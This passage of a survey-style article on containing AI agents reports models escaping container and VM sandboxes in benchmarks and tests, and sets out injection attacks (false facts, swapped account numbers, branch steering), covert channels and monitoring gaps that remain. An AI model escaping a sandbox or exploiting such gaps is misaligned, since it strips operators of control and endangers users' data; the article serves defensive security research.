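Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every scenario of the UK AI Security Institute's container benchmark, which is built on known weaknesses. Dinaburg (2026) reports in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that an OpenAI model repeatedly escaped from an ordinary virtual machine in an August test at the security company Trail of Bits.

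Neither result shows how often a model would escape from a well-configured, fully patched system. The benchmark's designers planted the weaknesses, left out active monitoring and excluded attacks on hypervisors. Dinaburg's test used one workstation with an older Linux release and some of the processor's protections switched off. The last round of his test is relevant to patched systems, though, because he had rebuilt the virtualization software from its latest source code and the model found flaws in it that nobody had reported.

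The same model did not escape from Firecracker, although it crashed the machine, according to a passage of Dinaburg's article quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026). But later, in October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* listed escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings of the AI agents the company had set to attack its own defences.

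It is also hard to know whether a system is well configured. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* mentions a model that found a way out that the benchmark's designers had not intended.

### Patches, small interfaces and disposable machines

Patching removes the flaws that an attacker can look up. In the benchmark's first round of results, AISI found that every successful breakout used a previously disclosed flaw. But installing every available update may not be enough. Some of the flaws in Dinaburg's test had fixes that had not reached his Linux release, in some cases because nobody had classified the flaws as security problems. There is also no patch for a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

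A smaller interface leaves fewer flaws to find. Dinaburg concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes far too much to an attacker, and that even a harmless feature such as a display adds to the exposure. One of the flaws was in a feature that only Windows XP and 2003 needed, according to a QEMU maintainer quoted by another reader on Schneier on Security. Operators can remove such features without losing anything they use. Firecracker's designers left them out from the start, which probably helps explain why an attack on it failed, though one failed attempt is weak evidence.

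Disposable machines limit how long a compromise lasts. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last only for the session. Suppose an agent works 250 sessions a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of compromise. If every session gets a fresh machine, the attacker controls 0.25 sessions a year on average. If the agent keeps one machine all year and nobody notices a compromise, the attacker controls about 29 on average.

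Discarding the sandbox removes an attacker only if they have left nothing outside it. Cowork's virtual machine works on a folder that belongs to the user, and instructions planted there would still be present in the next session. Rebuilding the machine also does not recover stolen data, and attackers can exploit the same flaw again until someone fixes it. On claude.ai, the drawback of disposal is that Claude has no lasting workspace and no access to the files on the user's computer.

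### Layered walls

Because any single barrier may fail, a designer can put one inside another. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a virtual machine as the minimum and to run containers inside it, with unneeded network access and other privileges removed.

Suppose each of two walls fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both walls fail together once in 10,000 attempts. Now let *s* be the probability of a shared weakness that defeats both at once, and *p* the probability that each wall fails for reasons of its own:

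probability that both fail = *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*²

With *s* at 1 in 500 and *p* at 1 in 100, this is 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.0001, or about 21 in 10,000. The shared weakness accounts for 20 of the 21.

| Probability of a shared weakness | Two walls fail, per 10,000 attempts | Three walls fail, per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 in 500 | 21 | 20 |

Adding a third wall with the same weakness barely helps, but making that weakness ten times rarer cuts the risk to about a seventh. Nobody can precisely measure *s*, the chance of a shared weakness, so designers look for walls that have little in common. Two nested containers depend on the same kernel, so both fail if it does. A container inside a virtual machine is better because the guest kernel and the virtual machine monitor are different programs. A shared administrator password or a shared, slow source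 of updates can still weaken both.

Failures can also be correlated because some attackers are more skilled than others. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled enough to defeat each wall 10% of the time and the rest never succeed. Each wall still fails once in 100 attempts on average, but both now fail 10 times in 10,000 instead of once, even though they share no flaw. Walls that resisted most human attackers may offer much less protection against a model that is good at finding all kinds of flaws.

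OpenAI added layered walls of this kind after the July incident, with separate network limits around each sandbox and around the wider cluster. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, the rights that stay in force when no task needs them. Like removing shared services, this lowers *s*, because a powerful account or a shared service can offer a way around several walls at once.

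### Three places for the enforcer

Some component has to check requests, hold the credentials and keep the log. How much survives a takeover depends on where that component runs.

The simplest place to put enforcement is beside the agent, on the same operating system. Claude Code does this on a developer's computer, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. This is fast and needs no second machine, but Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt, or a tired user's approval, can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox. A flaw in the kernel would also expose the process.

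Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine for isolation. In its first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, including the loop that calls the model and runs its tools. The hypervisor outside determined which of the user's folders the machine could access, and the user's credentials stayed on the host. No process on the host had the authority to grant an exception, so injected text could not trigger one.

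While the loop ran inside the virtual machine, any failure during the machine's startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the loop to the host so that Claude can still respond and help the user fix the fault, and kept code execution in the virtual machine. It considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and connections the agent's code can use. That reasoning holds for the code, and an attacker who takes over the virtual machine no longer controls the loop. But the loop now processes the model's output on the host, where a flaw in the loop could expose more than before.

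Anthropic also moved local tool servers, the programs that connect the agent to other software, out of the virtual machine. Some of them had to run on the host to reach a database or another local program, and the servers were harder to audit inside the virtual machine. Cowork now treats them like any other software a user installs, so the virtual machine does not limit what injected text can make them do.

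A check placed outside the confined program can still be wrong. For instance, Cowork has to resolve shortcuts before it compares a file's path with the permitted folders, because a shortcut inside a permitted folder can lead out of it. Across Anthropic's products, the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp proved dependable, and the part that failed was an allowlist proxy that Anthropic wrote itself.

A third option is to put the enforcer in a separate virtual machine that the hardware protects even from the host.

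| Where the enforcer runs | If the attacker controls the agent's kernel | If the attacker also controls the host |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the agent | Enforcement fails | Enforcement fails |
| On the host, outside the agent's virtual machine | Enforcement holds | Enforcement fails |
| In a separate hardware-protected machine | Enforcement holds | Enforcement holds, though the host can stop the machines from running |

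### Airlock

Airlock, which Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft published in November 2026, takes the third approach. It relies on confidential virtual machines, whose memory the host's operating system and hypervisor cannot read or change. Some recent processor designs support these machines, and Airlock uses Arm's version. It runs the agent and its tools in one confidential machine and enforces the policy from a second, called the Airlock machine.

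Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls everything in the agent's machine, including the kernel, and that the host may be malicious and cooperating with the agent. They trust the hardware, its firmware and the Airlock machine. They exclude physical attacks, denial of service and the misuse of services that the policy allows from their threat model.

To set up Airlock, the user gives the Airlock machine lists of permitted network destinations and file paths, along with any credentials the agent needs. The Airlock machine and the agent's machine then each give the firmware a policy that identifies the other by a hash, a short fingerprint of its starting state. If the policies agree and the fingerprints match, the firmware creates an area of memory that only these two machines can use. It also removes any memory that the agent's machine shared with the host. Neither the agent's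 machine nor the host can undo these changes while the machines run.

The agent's machine has no disk or network connection that it can use on its own. If the photo viewer ran there and requested a picture, the machine's kernel would put the request in the shared memory, and the Airlock machine would check the path before serving the file. An attacker who controlled the kernel could keep requesting the tax return, but the Airlock machine would refuse every request. The attacker could not skip the check, because the agent's machine can reach the file only through the Airlock machine.

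When the agent tries to open a network connection, a small helper beside the agent intercepts the call and forwards it to the Airlock machine. That machine checks the destination and the type of request, and opens the connection itself. It also adds the real credentials to approved requests, as Claude Code's proxy can, so the agent never holds them. An attacker who takes over the helper can invent requests, but the Airlock machine already treats every request as untrusted.

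The Airlock machine also logs file requests and connections. It links the records by hash so that later changes can be detected, and copies them to an outside ledger that allows additions but not changes. It holds each new encrypted web connection until the connection's record is in the ledger. It doesn't hold file accesses, and copies their records every two seconds. If an attacker later took over the Airlock machine too, the enforcement would fail, but the earlier log would survive except for the last few seconds of file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted web requests.

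Abdollahi and colleagues report losses of under 15% for file access and for the delay of short messages, and of half or more for network bandwidth, though their detailed measurements vary more than that.

| Measurement | Result with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Round trip of a 64-byte message | 12% faster |
| Round trip of a 256-kilobyte message | More than twice as long |
| Bulk transfer between agent and enforcer | 51–70% less data per second |
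| Most file reads and writes | At most 14% slower |
| Small writes forced to disk at once | 35% fewer per second, each taking 2.5 times as long |
| Complete agent task | 7% longer, or 11% with the outside ledger |

The figure of under 15% for files excludes writes that a program forces to disk immediately, as databases often do to avoid losing data. Even with the loss of bandwidth, the slowest transfer ran at 4.1 gigabits a second, which was still faster than the test board's 2.5-gigabit network card.

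Complete tasks took about 7% longer with Airlock. Work on the local machine took 33% longer, but calls to the model made up more than 70% of the total time. The 7% is a rough figure because it comes from 12 tasks run six times each, and the agent took a different number of steps from run to run. Tasks that mostly used the disk finished 4% sooner with Airlock, probably by chance. No commercial processor with Arm's feature was available, so all the timings come from an inexpensive board that imitates it in software. Abdollahi and colleagues expect real hardware to be faster.

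Airlock leaves some channels open. The agent's machine still has to contact the host for a few operations, such as reading the settings of its virtual devices, and it could encode data in the values or timing of these accesses. Lampson's covert channels also remain, because the host schedules both machines and they share its processor. On current interrupt hardware, the host can see that one machine is signalling the other. An agent could also still leak private data through permitted routes, for example by posting it on an approved site.

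The trusted computing base is not especially small, since the Airlock machine has its own complete Linux kernel and Airlock adds about 12,600 lines of new code across the whole system. Abdollahi and colleagues tested whether the design works and how fast it runs, but their case for its security rests on analysis rather than attempts to break it. The new code deserves the closest scrutiny because Anthropic's weak point was a component it had built itself. Moving the design to Intel or AMD processors would need those companies' cooperation.

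### What isolation hides from security software

Many organisations install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs and files on each computer for signs of an attack. This software cannot see inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, which appears as a single process, because the isolation that keeps the agent from the host's files also prevents the host's security software from observing the agent. Anthropic lists this among the risks it had missed. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

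The organisation could install security software inside the virtual machine to monitor every program there, but an attacker who took over the guest kernel could disable the software or make it report that nothing was wrong. The software would also need a connection to the organisation's other systems, which would add another gap in the isolation. Confidential machines make it harder to monitor from outside instead, because they are designed to keep the host from reading their memory.

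An enforcer outside the agent's machine can at least record what crosses the boundary. Airlock's log records which files the agent opened and which hosts it contacted, under which policy. It adds a record every ten seconds even when nothing happens, so an investigator can tell an idle agent from a stopped log. The log does not capture what the agent computed between records, or why it made a request that the policy allowed. An operator can also notice some failed escapes without seeing inside the sandbox. In the longer runs by Marchand and colleagues, all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures left the sandbox unresponsive.

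An AI agent's model usually runs on a company's servers, outside the sandbox where its commands run, so monitors on those servers can also examine its output before any command starts. OpenAI now does this for its strongest models in training and testing. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, and send anything suspicious for a more thorough automated investigation of the agent's actions and any available reasoning.

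OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they cannot. An agent that has already found a way out could copy a great deal of data in that hour.

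## Separating data and authority inside the agent

Sandboxing an agent does not help when its task requires access to two things that should be kept apart. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the plumber's invoice in their email and pay it. The assistant must be able to read a mailbox that anyone can send messages to, and to move money. A virtual machine can keep it away from the rest of the computer, but it still needs access to both the mailbox and the bank account.

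An ordinary agent reads the email and the invoice into its context window, where any text in them can affect its next step. An attacker could tamper with the invoice to try to make the agent do something else, such as forward the user's bank statements, or could change only the account number or the amount. Several research groups have tried to rebuild compartments inside the agent, so that the invoice can supply data for the payment without controlling what the agent does.

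### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program. The planning model receives only the user's request and a description of the tools. For the invoice, it might write a program with four steps:

1. Find the latest email from the plumber.
2. Open the attachment.
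3. Ask the second model for the total and the account number.
4. Pay that total to that account.

The interpreter runs this program. The second, "quarantined" model reads the attachment but has no tools, and the interpreter stores its answers as variables. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model cannot send instructions to the planning model and can only change the value of a variable. If the attachment contains an order to forward bank statements, the quarantined model may try to obey it, but the program has no step that forwards anything, so the only result is a strange answer to the question about the total.

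Willison proposed splitting the models this way in 2023. The split protects the sequence of steps but not the values, so an attacker could still substitute another account number. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and a list of who may read it. It calls these tags capabilities, but they label data, unlike Capsicum's capabilities, which give access to a resource. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that examines the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

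*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) uses a formal model of CaMeL to work through a similar task, in which an agent sends a message to an address it finds in an email. Injected text cannot change the message's subject or body. The address stays marked as untrusted because the quarantined model took it from the email, and a policy can take that into account.

Someone still has to decide what the policy for payments should be.

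| Where the payment's values may come from | Honest invoice | Attacker changes the account number | Attacker raises the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the attachment | Paid | Attacker gets the money | User overpays |
| Account from the user's records, total from the attachment | Paid, if the records include the plumber | No effect | User overpays the plumber |
| The same, with a limit of $500 | Paid, if under $500 | No effect | User pays $500 at most |
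| Neither from the attachment | Not paid | No effect | No effect |

The last policy is the safest, but the user then has to do most of the work, opening the invoice and typing in the total.

Planning everything in advance is also awkward because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that the planner needed a full description of each tool's output format to complete a reasonable share of tasks. It considers writing these descriptions a modest, one-time job. Unexpected content is harder to handle, for example if the attachment turns out to hold two invoices. *Learning to Inject* (2026), a paper on generating injections automatically, argues that designs like CaMeL sacrifice the flexibility that makes agents useful, but accepts that a fixed plan prevents injected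 text from changing the sequence of steps.

However, attackers can exploit branches in a plan. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. According to *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), this version is still vulnerable to "branch steering", in which an attacker manipulates what is on the screen so that the agent takes a valid but unintended action. If the program for the invoice included a branch that pays again after a failed payment, a fake error message could trigger a second payment. CaMeL's policies might not catch this, because they cannot express requirements about time or order. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic to the design for such rules.

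### Tests with false facts

Most tests of prompt injection use commands that divert the agent to a different task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and six other defences against attacks that corrupt the task already in progress. Its 90 cases involve an office assistant that deals with vendors, a maintenance bot for a software project and an agent that settles disputes in an online marketplace. In each case, the user's request determines which source is authoritative, and the attacker controls a different source that the agent has to read. In one, the platform's record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the amount as $1,074.99.

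The researchers wrote several attacks for each case, aimed at the same harmful result. Some give a direct instruction, while others state a false rule or fact. In a dispute over a faulty camera, for example, a planted instruction to deny the refund worked on none of the five models tested, but an invented report from the manufacturer's service centre worked on three.

The table shows average results for the five models. The last column is successful attacks divided by tasks completed under attack.

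| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks per 100 completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% | 20 |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% | 12 |
| A model that removes suspected injections (DRIFT) | 6.6% | 98.0% | 93.3% | 7 |
| Checking that trustworthy evidence supports each action (ARGUS) | 9.8% | 78.9% | 69.8% | 14 |
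| Rules on tools and their inputs, written by a model (Progent) | 15.4% | 74.9% | 65.0% | 24 |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% | 9 |

CaMeL blocked nearly all attacks, but it also blocked most legitimate tasks. It let through about as many attacks per completed task as DRIFT did. Zhang and colleagues wrote CaMeL's policies themselves and required values such as recipients and amounts to come from trusted fields, much like the last row of the payment table.

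That comparison makes DRIFT look stronger than it is. DRIFT depends on a model recognising the injected text, and adaptive attacks have beaten most defences of that kind. Zhang and colleagues did rewrite some attacks to avoid detection, but they tuned them against a separate detector. CaMeL's refusals don't depend on recognising an attack. The benchmark is also unusually hard for CaMeL, because the agent has to look up many of the decisive values as it works. A looser policy would have allowed more tasks and probably more attacks. CaMeL's results also depended on the model, with 6.7% of tasks completed using DeepSeek V3.1 and 21.1% using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

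False statements were harder to filter out than direct instructions. DRIFT cut the success rate of direct instructions from 15.0% to 2.4%, but cut that of false statements about the current situation only from 18.6% to 12.1%. Such statements look like the ordinary data the agent needs for its task.

Zhang and colleagues define an injection as text meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. If the user's records show that the plumber quoted $180, an invoice for $480 contradicts a better source, and a check could catch it. If the user asked the agent to pay whatever amount is on the invoice, the invoice is the authority on the amount, and a false total is ordinary misinformation. In that case, the agent could trace the $480 to the right document, satisfy every policy and still overpay.

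### Information-flow labels in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step as it goes along but hides untrusted data from it. Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. Anything derived from two pieces of data gets the stricter label of each kind. It is untrusted if either source is, and its permitted readers are those on both lists:

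readers(*A* and *B* combined) = readers(*A*) ∩ readers(*B*)

If the user and the plumber may both read the invoice, but only the user may read the bank statement, only the user may read a message based on both documents. FIDES would not send that message to the plumber. A second rule allows actions with serious consequences, such as payments, only if they depend on trusted data.

With these rules alone, an ordinary agent would get stuck as soon as it opened an email, because everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planning model only the variables' names. For the invoice, the planning model would have a quarantined model check whether any of the emails contains one, with "yes" and "no" as the only allowed outputs. The quarantined model would then extract the payment details into a variable, which the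 planning model would pass to the payment tool without seeing its contents.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can let the planning model act on it. A choice among eight known suppliers carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An attacker who corrupted that answer could at worst make the agent choose the wrong supplier. But the payment details are still untrusted. A strict policy blocks their use, and a looser one that checks only the decision to pay leaves the user exposed to a false total, as in CaMeL.

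Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks, none succeeded against the ordinary agent or FIDES. The checks therefore stopped the attacks, and hiding the data recovered some of the work that the checks would otherwise have blocked. These are the shares of tasks completed with OpenAI's GPT-4o when there was no attack:

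| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average | 84% | 42% | 50% |

With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Better models used the variables more skilfully, but FIDES still failed some tasks by design. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment, and FIDES blocks these tasks because the file is untrusted. The plumber's invoice poses the same problem.

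The result of zero successful attacks depends on how the researchers assigned labels and counted attacks. They marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, but the owner of a real mailbox doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. They also inspected the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful and stopped counting some as successes, including attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. Altered text can still mislead the user into making a bad payment.

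Hiding data can also lead the planning model to guess. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The model could see amounts and dates but not descriptions, so it judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password, which broke no rule.

FIDES does not stop an observer from inferring private information from the agent's choice of actions. Preventing that would require forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read private data. The calls to the quarantined model also take extra time and computation, which Costa and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce.

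### A separate environment for each app

While CaMeL and FIDES separate data by where it came from, *IsolateGPT* (2024) separates the third-party apps an agent uses. In an ordinary agent, all the apps' descriptions and functions share one memory, and the model can pass data directly between apps. IsolateGPT runs each app in its own environment and, as Rashidi describes it, lets apps interact only through defined interfaces that require permission. The isolation added less than 30% overhead for most queries tested, and *IsolateGPT* reports no loss of functionality.

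If the user had also installed a malicious calendar app, this arrangement would keep it from reading the invoice or interfering with the payment. But the mail app has to give the account number to the payment app, and the interface between them will transmit the number even if it is false.

### Limits on what a browser agent can do

CaMeL and FIDES need tools with clear meanings, such as "pay" or "send". A browser agent mostly clicks and types, and the same click can open a message or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer, so rules about clicks are almost useless. Meng and colleagues found that even a ban on going directly to a particular site failed, because the agent looked the site up in a search engine and clicked the result.

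Their system, ceLLMate, checks the requests the browser sends to websites. The request that adds a new login key to a GitLab account is the same however the agent reaches the button, so a rule can identify it. Each site would publish an "agent sitemap" that lists its requests and what they do. Developers or administrators would write policies based on the sitemap, and a language model would choose the ones that fit the user's task. For the invoice, a bank's policy might permit payments only below an amount the model fills in.

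Meng and colleagues built ceLLMate as a Chrome extension. It blocked prompt injection attacks from the WASP benchmark and added 7.25 to 15% to response times. The best models chose and filled in the right policies more than 94% of the time. At 94%, an agent that performs 20 tasks a day would use a wrong policy about once a day. An overly narrow policy makes the task fail, and an overly broad one may help an attacker.

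ceLLMate relies on web sites to publish sitemaps. Meng and colleagues expect them to do so because sites already publish similar security information and want to protect their users. Companies trying to keep agents out altogether have less reason to publish them. ceLLMate also doesn't track where data came from, so it would allow a $480 payment under a $500 limit whether the figure came from the user or an attacker.

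*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that limits Chrome's Gemini-based agent to two sets of origins for each task. The agent can read pages from the first set, and can read, click and type on pages from the second. A gating function that never processes web content decides which origins are relevant, and Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including advertisements embedded in a permitted page. As of December 2025, Google had implemented only a simpler version that tracks just the second set.

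If the plumber's email is already open, the agent needs to read the mail site but act only on the bank's site. If it has to search the mailbox, it also needs to be able to click and type there, and injected text could then make it send mail. Unlike a limit based on origins, ceLLMate can distinguish a request to search the mailbox from a request to send mail.

Chrome has further protections for such cases. A second model checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. This model receives only a description of the action, so text on a web page cannot reach it directly. Chrome also limits the web addresses that the agent generates to known public ones, because an address can carry private data. The agent must ask the user before opening a banking site, and it is supposed to pause before a payment. Parker gives no figures for attacks stopped or tasks completed. Google offers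 up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of these boundaries.

### Permissions that end with the subtask

The assistant needs permission to make a payment only during the few seconds the payment takes. If it keeps that permission for the rest of the session, an attacker can use it through an injection in the next email the assistant reads. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) takes its title from this leftover access and presents PORTICO, a reference monitor that removes it from coding agents.

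PORTICO enforces a contract, written before the task begins, that specifies what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end each permission, and what is always forbidden. In the main example, an agent starts with access to one source file and its test. When it requests a second file, PORTICO checks the contract and issues a temporary handle. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the handle and refuses to let the agent reuse it. PORTICO accepts only events reported by trusted software, such as a test run that PORTICO itself started, so the model cannot prolong or end a permission by declaring that it has finished. For the invoice, the corresponding event would be the bank's confirmation of the payment.

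Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO mainly with Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight model. In 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources, the agent broke the contract in 86% of runs in an ordinary sandbox and in none with PORTICO. In 37 tasks that often needed extra access partway through, the agent completed 87% with PORTICO and 97% in the sandbox. When PORTICO issued no temporary permissions, the agent completed only 21%.

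The absence of violations is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what the researcher counted as a violation. To isolate the effect of withdrawing permissions, Santos-Grueiro separately compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. Afterwards, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, and the other version allowed all ten.

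Withdrawal can also interrupt legitimate work. PORTICO completed 31 of 42 further runs based on real software projects, while the version without withdrawal completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early, and some models did not request a new one. Withdrawal does not erase what the agent has already read. An assistant that loses access to the mailbox still has the contents of the invoice in its context window and can send them through any outlet it has left.

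### Writing a policy for an unknown task

PORTICO needs a contract before the agent starts, and each of the other designs also needs a person or program to decide what the task permits. A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs because the app does roughly the same job every day, but an agent's job depends on what the user types next. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else.

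If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different policy. By then its context window contains text from the issue, which an attacker may have written, and that text could influence the choice of the new policy. Restarting with an empty context is safe but loses everything the agent has learned.

The invoice makes the problem harder still. A tight policy would allow one payment of a specific amount, but the user has not seen the invoice and doesn't know the amount. That amount appears only in the invoice, which is the document the policy is supposed to guard against. The agent may also have to follow some of the invoice's instructions, such as quoting a reference number with the payment. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that whether an instruction is useful or harmful depends on where it came from and how much it changes the task. Current agents have trouble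 telling where an instruction came from.

Letting a language model write the policy does not solve this. Progent does this, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues it allowed nearly as many attacks as an agent with no defence. In a detailed check of two models, it blocked only 8 of 116 harmful tool calls. The attacks used the same tools as the real task and changed only their inputs, so a policy that permitted the task generally permitted the attack too.

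Rashidi's survey of 39 papers found that every enforcement mechanism it covered assumes an honest policy author and that none deals with mistakes in the policy itself. It also found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs and permission systems on a shared benchmark. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy matches what the user meant, and proposes pairing automatic policy writing with formal verification. But formal verification needs a precise statement of what the user wants, which a request like "pay it" does not provide.

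The problem is more manageable when tasks repeat. Santos-Grueiro found that eight templates could reproduce the structure of 35 of 36 contracts held back for testing. A company that pays invoices every day can write one careful policy that takes account numbers from its supplier records and checks each total against a purchase order. Few people keep purchase orders for household services, and a personal assistant may get requests several times a day that nobody has written a policy for.

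## Why isolation is loosened or left off

When no policy fits a task, either the task fails or someone makes an exception. The person who can grant the exception is often the one waiting for the result, and a broad exception usually takes less effort to write than a narrow one.

### One coding session

Suppose a developer of the photo viewer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent runs in a sandbox where it can read and write only the project folder and has no network access. The tests fail because they need sample photos from elsewhere in the home folder, so the developer gives the agent access to the home folder. Then a library won't install, so the developer allows connections to the package registry. Finally, the agent needs the bug report, so the developer adds a connector that lets the agent read and comment on the project's issue tracker through the developer's account.

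| Latest exception | Places the agent can read | Ways to send data out | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Home folder | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Package registry | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Issue tracker | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Giving the agent access to the home folder exposes the tax return, but the agent has no way to send it anywhere yet. Allowing connections to the package registry can let the agent upload data as well as download packages, and those packages contain text written by strangers. The agent then has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The connector gives the agent another way to send data out and exposes it to text from anyone who can file a bug report.

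The first task needed only one folder of photos, one download and one bug report. The next day, the developer asks the agent to correct a spelling mistake. This needs none of the three exceptions to the agent's isolation, but all of them still apply. Unnecessary permissions cause no errors, so nobody has a reason to look for them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real products. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent's software often offers to run it again outside, and repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off altogether. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a single file outside the project. The approval prompt included an option to stop asking about the editing command, which can change other files too.

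Users often exempt commands from permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The figure was 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules that allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

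### What approval prompts achieve

The 93% approval rate that Chen and Lin cite comes from Anthropic, which later reported a rate of 97% for Claude Code's permission prompts. The company attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. Claude Code's sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, because commands that stayed inside its boundary could run without approval.

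An approval rate is weak evidence about safety. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, while a user who never reads the prompts approves 100%. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although they can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

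The 84% figure is a reduction in permission prompts and doesn't measure how much harm was avoided. The 16 of every 100 prompts that remain are likely to matter more than average, because many concern actions that cross the sandbox boundary. The figure doesn't show whether users read them more carefully.

Experienced users turn on full automatic approval about twice as often as new ones. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of them, and the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic interprets the two increases as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when the agent goes off track. But more interruptions could also mean that more goes wrong when nobody checks beforehand, and an interruption comes too late if the agent has already sent a password.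 People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start.

In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits earlier research, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), showing that people attend less to repeated warnings over time.

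Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 89.6%. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at stake, and people may be more careful on their own computers. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its product.

### How many people use a sandbox

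There is little public data on how many people sandbox their coding agents. Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of these users, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one.

Of the 35 respondents who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered one and 11 didn't know of any good options. Nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort, as did six of the seven who had stopped using one. (Respondents could choose several answers.) Among current and former users, the most common complaints were about setting up tools and logins from scratch, getting network connections to work and sharing files with the host.

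Prasakis recruited respondents from a professional network, a startup community in Zurich and a university course, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. Prasakis therefore expects the real rate of sandbox use to be well below 38%. Even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The rate also depends on what counts as using a sandbox. Seven of the 35 said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, and counting them as sandbox users would raise the rate to 49%.

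### Harm without an attacker

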